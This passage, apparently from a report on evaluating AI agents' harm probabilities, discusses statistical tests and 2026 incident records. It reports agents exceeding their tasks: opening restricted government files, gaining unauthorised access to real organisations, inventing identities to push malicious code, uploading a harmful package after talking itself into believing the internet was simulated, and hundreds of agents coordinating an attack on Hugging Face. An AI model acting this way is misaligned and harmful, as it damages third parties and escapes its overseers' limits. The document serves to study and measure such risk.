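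The result assumes that the true theory is among those considered, with a prior weight above zero. If a yearly tax script reads the directory but none of the theories includes such a script, no amount of data can make the true theory plausible. The theories that best predict the data overall then become the most plausible, and they may still be wrong about the harm. The assumption is least likely to hold for unfamiliar harms, where a bound would be most valuable. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to obtain data that are informative about harm.

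A bound needs a different test from an estimate. If an agent says "10%" for each of 1,000 actions, both 20 harms and 300 harms would count against it, but if it says "at most 10%", only the 300 would. Scoring a bound with the Brier score or calibration error would penalise the agent for the caution the question asked for. If a stated bound of 1% holds for 1,000 actions, the tester should expect no more than about 10 harms, and 16 or more would happen less than 5% of the time. About 300 runs without harm are enough to support "at most 1%" with 95% confidence.

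An agent can pass this test by answering "at most 100%" every time, so the tester also has to measure how tight the bounds are, for example by counting the harmless actions that a threshold on the bound would block. Like a calibration test, it checks only the group's average, so it can accept a bound that is too low for a riskier subgroup.

### Checks that need no outcomes

A tester can find some errors in an agent's stated probabilities without any record of harm, because the probabilities have to be consistent with one another. The tester can ask the agent related questions in separate conversations, so that it can't adjust one answer to match another, and look for contradictions.

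| Questions | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Will somebody lose files within a day of this deletion? Within a week? | The second is at least as high as the first |
| Will somebody need the files? Will somebody need them and be unable to recover them? | The second is no higher than the first |
| How likely is harm? How likely is it with a backup, and without one? How likely is a backup? | The first is the average of the next two, weighted by the chance of a backup |
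| How likely is harm from one such deletion? From at least one of 1,000 independent ones? | With $p$ for the first, the second is $1-(1-p)^{1000}$ |

Whether the first check is valid depends on the wording. The chance that a harm has happened by a given date can't fall as the date moves later, but the chance that someone is without her files on a given date can fall, because people restore backups.

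The last check is useful for rare harms because it turns a tiny probability into an ordinary one. An agent that gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm for one deletion should give a 9.5% chance that at least one of 1,000 deletions causes harm. If it says 50%, that implies a risk of about 7 in 10,000 for each deletion. The formula assumes that every deletion has the same known risk, so the tester has to state this in the question.

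If an agent's stated probabilities contradict each other, at least one is wrong. For example, if it gives a 2% chance of harm within a day and a 1% chance within a week, at least one of these is off by half a percentage point or more. But the contradiction doesn't show which one is wrong. If a developer resolves it by raising the second answer to 2%, both could still be far too low.

Consistent answers can also be badly wrong. If an agent divides every harm probability by ten, its answers still rise with the time window and average correctly over backups. An agent that answers 0% to every question about harm passes all four checks.

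## Incident reports and deployment records

When an agent damages a real system, investigators can observe the consequences directly instead of emulating them or inferring them from a transcript. In 2026, several organisations published accounts of agents that went beyond their tasks and acted on other people's systems. It is hard to calculate from these accounts how often agents cause harm, because most describe only the runs that went wrong.

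### Harms without a denominator

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the case in a review of "billions" of evaluation and training runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. One harm in billions of runs is not a useful frequency, because few of those runs can have involved a government website with restricted files. A tester would need to know how often agents encountered such a restriction and how often they respected it.

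The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published an *Incident Report* in August 2026 that gives both the total number of runs and how many had incidents, so readers can calculate a rate. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

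Unsanctioned action occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, with a 95% interval from about 4.5% to 14.4%. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so the frequency of harm was 0 in 122, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%.

The 8.2% also depends on which models AISI tested. Both actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have come from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

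| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The test conditions differed from ordinary use as well. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The agents had no instructions to leave real people alone, and the runs had no live monitoring. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within its scope, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

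Another limit is that AISI examined these 122 runs because a security alert had gone off during one of them. If it had run nine other evaluations of the same size without any trouble, the frequency over all ten would be 0.8%. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which could provide a frequency based on more runs.

A denominator can also be too large. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a July 2026 search of 141,006 of the company's own evaluation runs, which found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. That is 1 run in 23,500, about 1,900 times lower than AISI's figure. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got in, while AISI also counted failed attempts. Much of the rest may come from differences in internet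 access. Agents could reach the internet in all of AISI's runs. Anthropic's 141,006 are runs in which Claude could have obtained access, and the six runs behind the three incidents all involved one partner's environments, which a misconfiguration had left connected. If only 1,000 of the runs had such an open connection, the frequency among them would be 0.6%.

### Labels that arrive late

The Medicare case has a detailed timeline, mostly from documents Information Age describes. The table shows what a tester with access to each organisation's records would have noted for the event "the agent opened files it had no permission to open".

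| Date in 2026 | What happened | Label from OpenAI's records | Label from the Australian government's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | No harm | No harm |
| 31 July | A tester scores June's actions | No harm | No harm |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the access by this date | Harm | No harm |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | Harm | No harm, because nobody has read the email |
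| 11 September | The agency reads the email | Harm | Under investigation |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | Harm | Harm |

Scoring in July would have rewarded the wrong forecast. Suppose one agent had given this action a 60% probability of opening restricted files and another had given it 5%. With the July label, their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.0025, so the second agent looks far better. With the September label, the scores are 0.16 and 0.90.

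Even the September label settles the outcome of only one event. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Australia's defence minister said the portal held aggregated data and no patient histories. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The label for the event "a patient's data leaked" is therefore "none found", which is only as reliable as the search behind it. When the prime minister announced the breach on 24 September, he said the agent might also have affected three other government websites.

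A harm can be public before anyone connects it to the agent that caused it. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* gives the dates for the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was affected. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that the agents were its own. For those four days, the harm was known, but the actions that caused it were still unlabelled in OpenAI's records.

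A tester should therefore record recent actions as "not yet known" instead of "no harm". Leaving these actions out is not enough, because an action is labeled harmful as soon as somebody notices the harm, but harmless only after enough time has passed. In the next example, 2% of actions end in harm. People have noticed 30% of the harms after one month, 60% after two and 90% after three, and a tester accepts "no harm" as final after three months.

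| Age of the actions | Actions | Ended in harm | Harms known so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,000 | 20 | 6 |
| 2 months | 1,000 | 20 | 12 |
| 3 months | 1,000 | 20 | 18 |

Counting every unknown action as harmless gives 36 harms in 3,000 actions, or 1.2%. Counting only the settled labels gives 36 harms among 1,018 actions, the 1,000 oldest and the 18 newer ones already known to be harmful, or 3.5%. Using only the oldest group gives 1.8%, which is nearly right but discards two thirds of the actions. With $G(a)$ for the share of harms that come to light within age $a$, the tester can keep them all:

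$$\hat q=\frac{\sum_i Y_i}{\sum_i G(a_i)}=\frac{36}{1{,}000\times(0.3+0.6+0.9)}=2\%.$$

$Y_i$ is 1 if action $i$ is known so far to have caused harm and 0 otherwise. Each action counts in the denominator only to the extent that a harm from it would have shown up by now.

This correction works only if harms come to light at a steady pace, and in 2026 they did not. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents date from April, but Anthropic found all three on 24 July, one day after it began a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. The same episode partly prompted the OpenAI review that uncovered the Medicare access, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. A delay curve fitted in June would have missed all of these harms, because nobody had looked for them yet. A public database can add a further delay. The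 OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry with a machine-written summary in its AI incident monitor, is dated 1 September but covers conduct between April and July. A tester who sorted harms by entry date would assign them to the wrong months.

Some harms are never discovered, so no delay curve can include them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, and the Australian government's systems had not detected the Medicare breach. The formula above therefore estimates only the frequency of harms that somebody eventually finds. A developer can find some of the other harms by searching a random sample of runs on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything seems to have gone wrong.

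### When the agent takes the setting for a simulation

In all of Anthropic's incidents, the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. They searched for a hidden piece of data, as the exercise required, which led them to three real organisations.

An agent that believes it is in a simulation will give a low probability of harm. A company that uses stated probabilities to protect real systems needs them to match what happens to those systems, even when the tester caused the agent's belief. If a tester scored each agent against the world it believed in, concluding that it was in a simulation would remove every harm from its record, and training on those scores would reward that conclusion.

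What actually happened is the right label, as long as the tester also includes the runs in which the message about the simulation was true. Suppose 10,000 runs have the same message, 10 of them have an open connection by mistake, and 9 of those 10 end in harm. Before the agent has seen anything else, the correct probability is 0.09% in every run, including the nine harmful ones. An agent that says 0.1% is almost perfectly calibrated. If the tester looks only at the ten connected runs, the same agent seems to be wrong by about 90 points, although the mistake was in the configuration.

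The message is a good excuse only until the agent sees evidence against it. Anthropic's models all saw some, and they responded differently.

| Model | Runs | What it concluded about the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Real in the end, though in two runs it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise | Continued |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Possibly real at first, then simulated | Continued |
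| Internal research model | 1 | Simulated for most of the run, then real | Stopped |

Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, but they show why a tester should ask for the probability again during a run. If an agent starts with a 1% chance that its target is real, then sees evidence 50 times more likely on a real system than in a simulation, it should raise that chance to 34%. If its action would cause harm in 90% of cases where the target is real, its probability of harm should rise from 0.9% to 30%. Under the company thresholds used earlier, this increase changes the decision from automatic approval to refusal.

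Mythos 5's run also shows that a low number can hide a sound judgement. The model's reasoning noted early on that uploading a harmful package to a public software registry would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet was real. It then talked itself into believing that the internet was simulated, partly because the computer's calendar showed the year 2026. The package went online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model's view of what the action would do in the real world was right, and its view of where it was acting was wrong. With $s$ for the probability that the setting is real and $h$ for the probability of harm if it is, the harm probability is

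$$p=s\,h .$$

A stated 1% probability of harm could mean a 1% chance that the system is real and certain harm if it is, or a system that is certainly real and a 1% chance of harm. If the tester asks separately for the probability that the system is real ($s$) and the probability of harm if it is ($h$), each can be scored on its own. Labels for $s$ are easy to get and require no harm, because a developer that has checked its configuration knows which runs are live, and some live runs can be harmless tasks such as looking up a public web page. For $h$, the tester can tell the agent to assume that the systems are real and use damage in a sandbox as the label, though a sandbox may not match the real system.

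AISI's incident would be harder to score this way. The agent's access to the open internet was intentional, and AISI's findings are mixed on when the agent understood that it was acting on real people and how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. A low harm probability from that agent could reflect a mistaken belief or plain disregard, and we couldn't tell which from the outcome alone.

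### Seven hundred agents and one attack

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a cybersecurity evaluation for which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages on a shared board and that about 700 of those (58%) joined the attack. If the agents had acted independently, the 95% margin of error on that share would be less than 3 percentage points either way, which is unusually precise for a harm frequency.

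But the agents did not act independently, so what one agent on the board did is good evidence of what the others did. After one agent found a way in and another reproduced it on the board, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined quickly. Many also ran on the same model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to one internal research model.

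Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be as informative. For $n$ agents in one group, with correlation $\rho$ between the outcomes of any two,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

| Correlation between two agents | Effective number of agents, out of 1,200 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

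Even a weak correlation removes most of the information. Measuring the correlation requires comparing several separate groups, not just one, but the attack's quick spread suggests that it was high.

One evaluation can't show whether the agents' stated probabilities were accurate. Suppose each of the 1,200 agents had stated a 1% probability of joining an unauthorised attack. The tester would expect 12 to join and would find 700. If an attack like this develops in 1 of 100 such evaluations, and 58% of the agents on the board then join, each agent's risk is about 0.6%, and 1% was slightly too high. If attacks develop in most evaluations, 1% was far too low. To find out how often they develop, the tester has to count separate evaluations, with no contact between agents in different ones, and average the scores within each.

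Dependence also invalidates the consistency check from the last section, which converted the probability that one action causes harm into the probability that at least one of many does. With 1,200 independent agents, each with a 0.58% chance of attacking, the chance that at least one attacks is 99.9%. In the example with the shared board, it is 1%.

The meaning of a label of 1 here depends on the question the agent was asked. "Will you take part in an unauthorised attack?" has about 700 positive labels. "Will Hugging Face suffer a breach that it would have escaped without you?" probably has very few, because if any single agent had stopped, the others would have carried on. Under the counterfactual definition of harm, almost none of the agents did harm individually, although together they plainly did.

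The smaller incidents have the same problem. AISI writes that its 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Another agent had left public instructions that later agents found and used. The runs therefore influenced each other, and the interval of 4.5% to 14.4% is too narrow. In Anthropic's review, four of the six runs reached the same company because it had the same name as the fictional target. If all six runs were independent, the upper end of the 95% interval for their frequency would be about 6 times the lower end. Counting those four runs as one incident leaves three independent incidents, and the upper end is then about 14 times the lower end.

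### What developers measure in ordinary use

All of these incidents happened during evaluations, so they don't show how often agents cause harm in everyday work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to providing a denominator for that rate. It analyses 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls (single requests by an agent to use a tool) from customers of Anthropic's public interface. Anthropic also studied sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent.

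| Measure | Result | Who assigned the label |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls that appear irreversible | 0.8% | Claude |
| Tool calls from agents that appear to have at least one safeguard | 80% | Claude |
| Tool calls with a person apparently involved | 73% | Claude |
| Claude Code turns that users interrupt | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | The users, by interrupting |
| Interruptions to supply missing context or corrections | 32% | Claude |

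Because the sample is so large, chance can move the 0.8% by only about 0.02 percentage points. Mistakes by the model judge could move it much more. If Claude caught 80% of the irreversible calls and wrongly marked 0.5% of the others, the true share would be about 0.4%. Anthropic validated the labels against internal data where it could, but for privacy reasons its staff can't inspect customers' calls. Some of the calls may also be simulated. For instance, Anthropic can't tell whether the financial trades Claude orders go through, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts are evaluations.

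Claude also rated the risk of each call from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (could cause substantial harm). Groups of calls that deployed fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, and those that retrieved patient records averaged 4.4. These ratings describe how bad a failure could be, not how likely it is, so a calibration test can't treat them as probabilities. Irreversible actions aren't necessarily harmful. Anthropic gives the example of emailing a customer, and most such emails do no damage.

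User interruptions are a poor record of near misses. In 17% of cases, people interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had what they needed. Experienced users interrupt more often partly because they approve fewer actions beforehand. They let Claude run without manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. A tester who treated interruptions as near misses would conclude that the same agent becomes more dangerous as its users gain experience. The table includes no count of actions that people later reversed or harms they narrowly prevented.

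Anthropic also found that Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has "some calibration" about its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Asking more often on harder tasks is at most weak evidence of discrimination. Measuring calibration would require stated probabilities and a record of what went wrong.

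These measurements are more useful for weighting results from elsewhere. Suppose sandbox tests find that 2% of irreversible actions and 0.01% of reversible ones end in harm. A test set with equal numbers of both would give a frequency of about 1%. With the shares from real use, it is

$$0.008\times2\%+0.992\times0.01\%\approx0.026\%,$$

or about 1 in 3,900. The shares are for individual tool calls, and Anthropic notes that this over-represents tasks with many steps, so they would not give the right frequency per task.

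The sample contains about 8,000 apparently irreversible calls, far more than the 1,500 a tester would have to follow up to estimate a harm frequency of 1%. Anthropic sees the calls but not what happens afterwards, so customers would have to report the outcomes.
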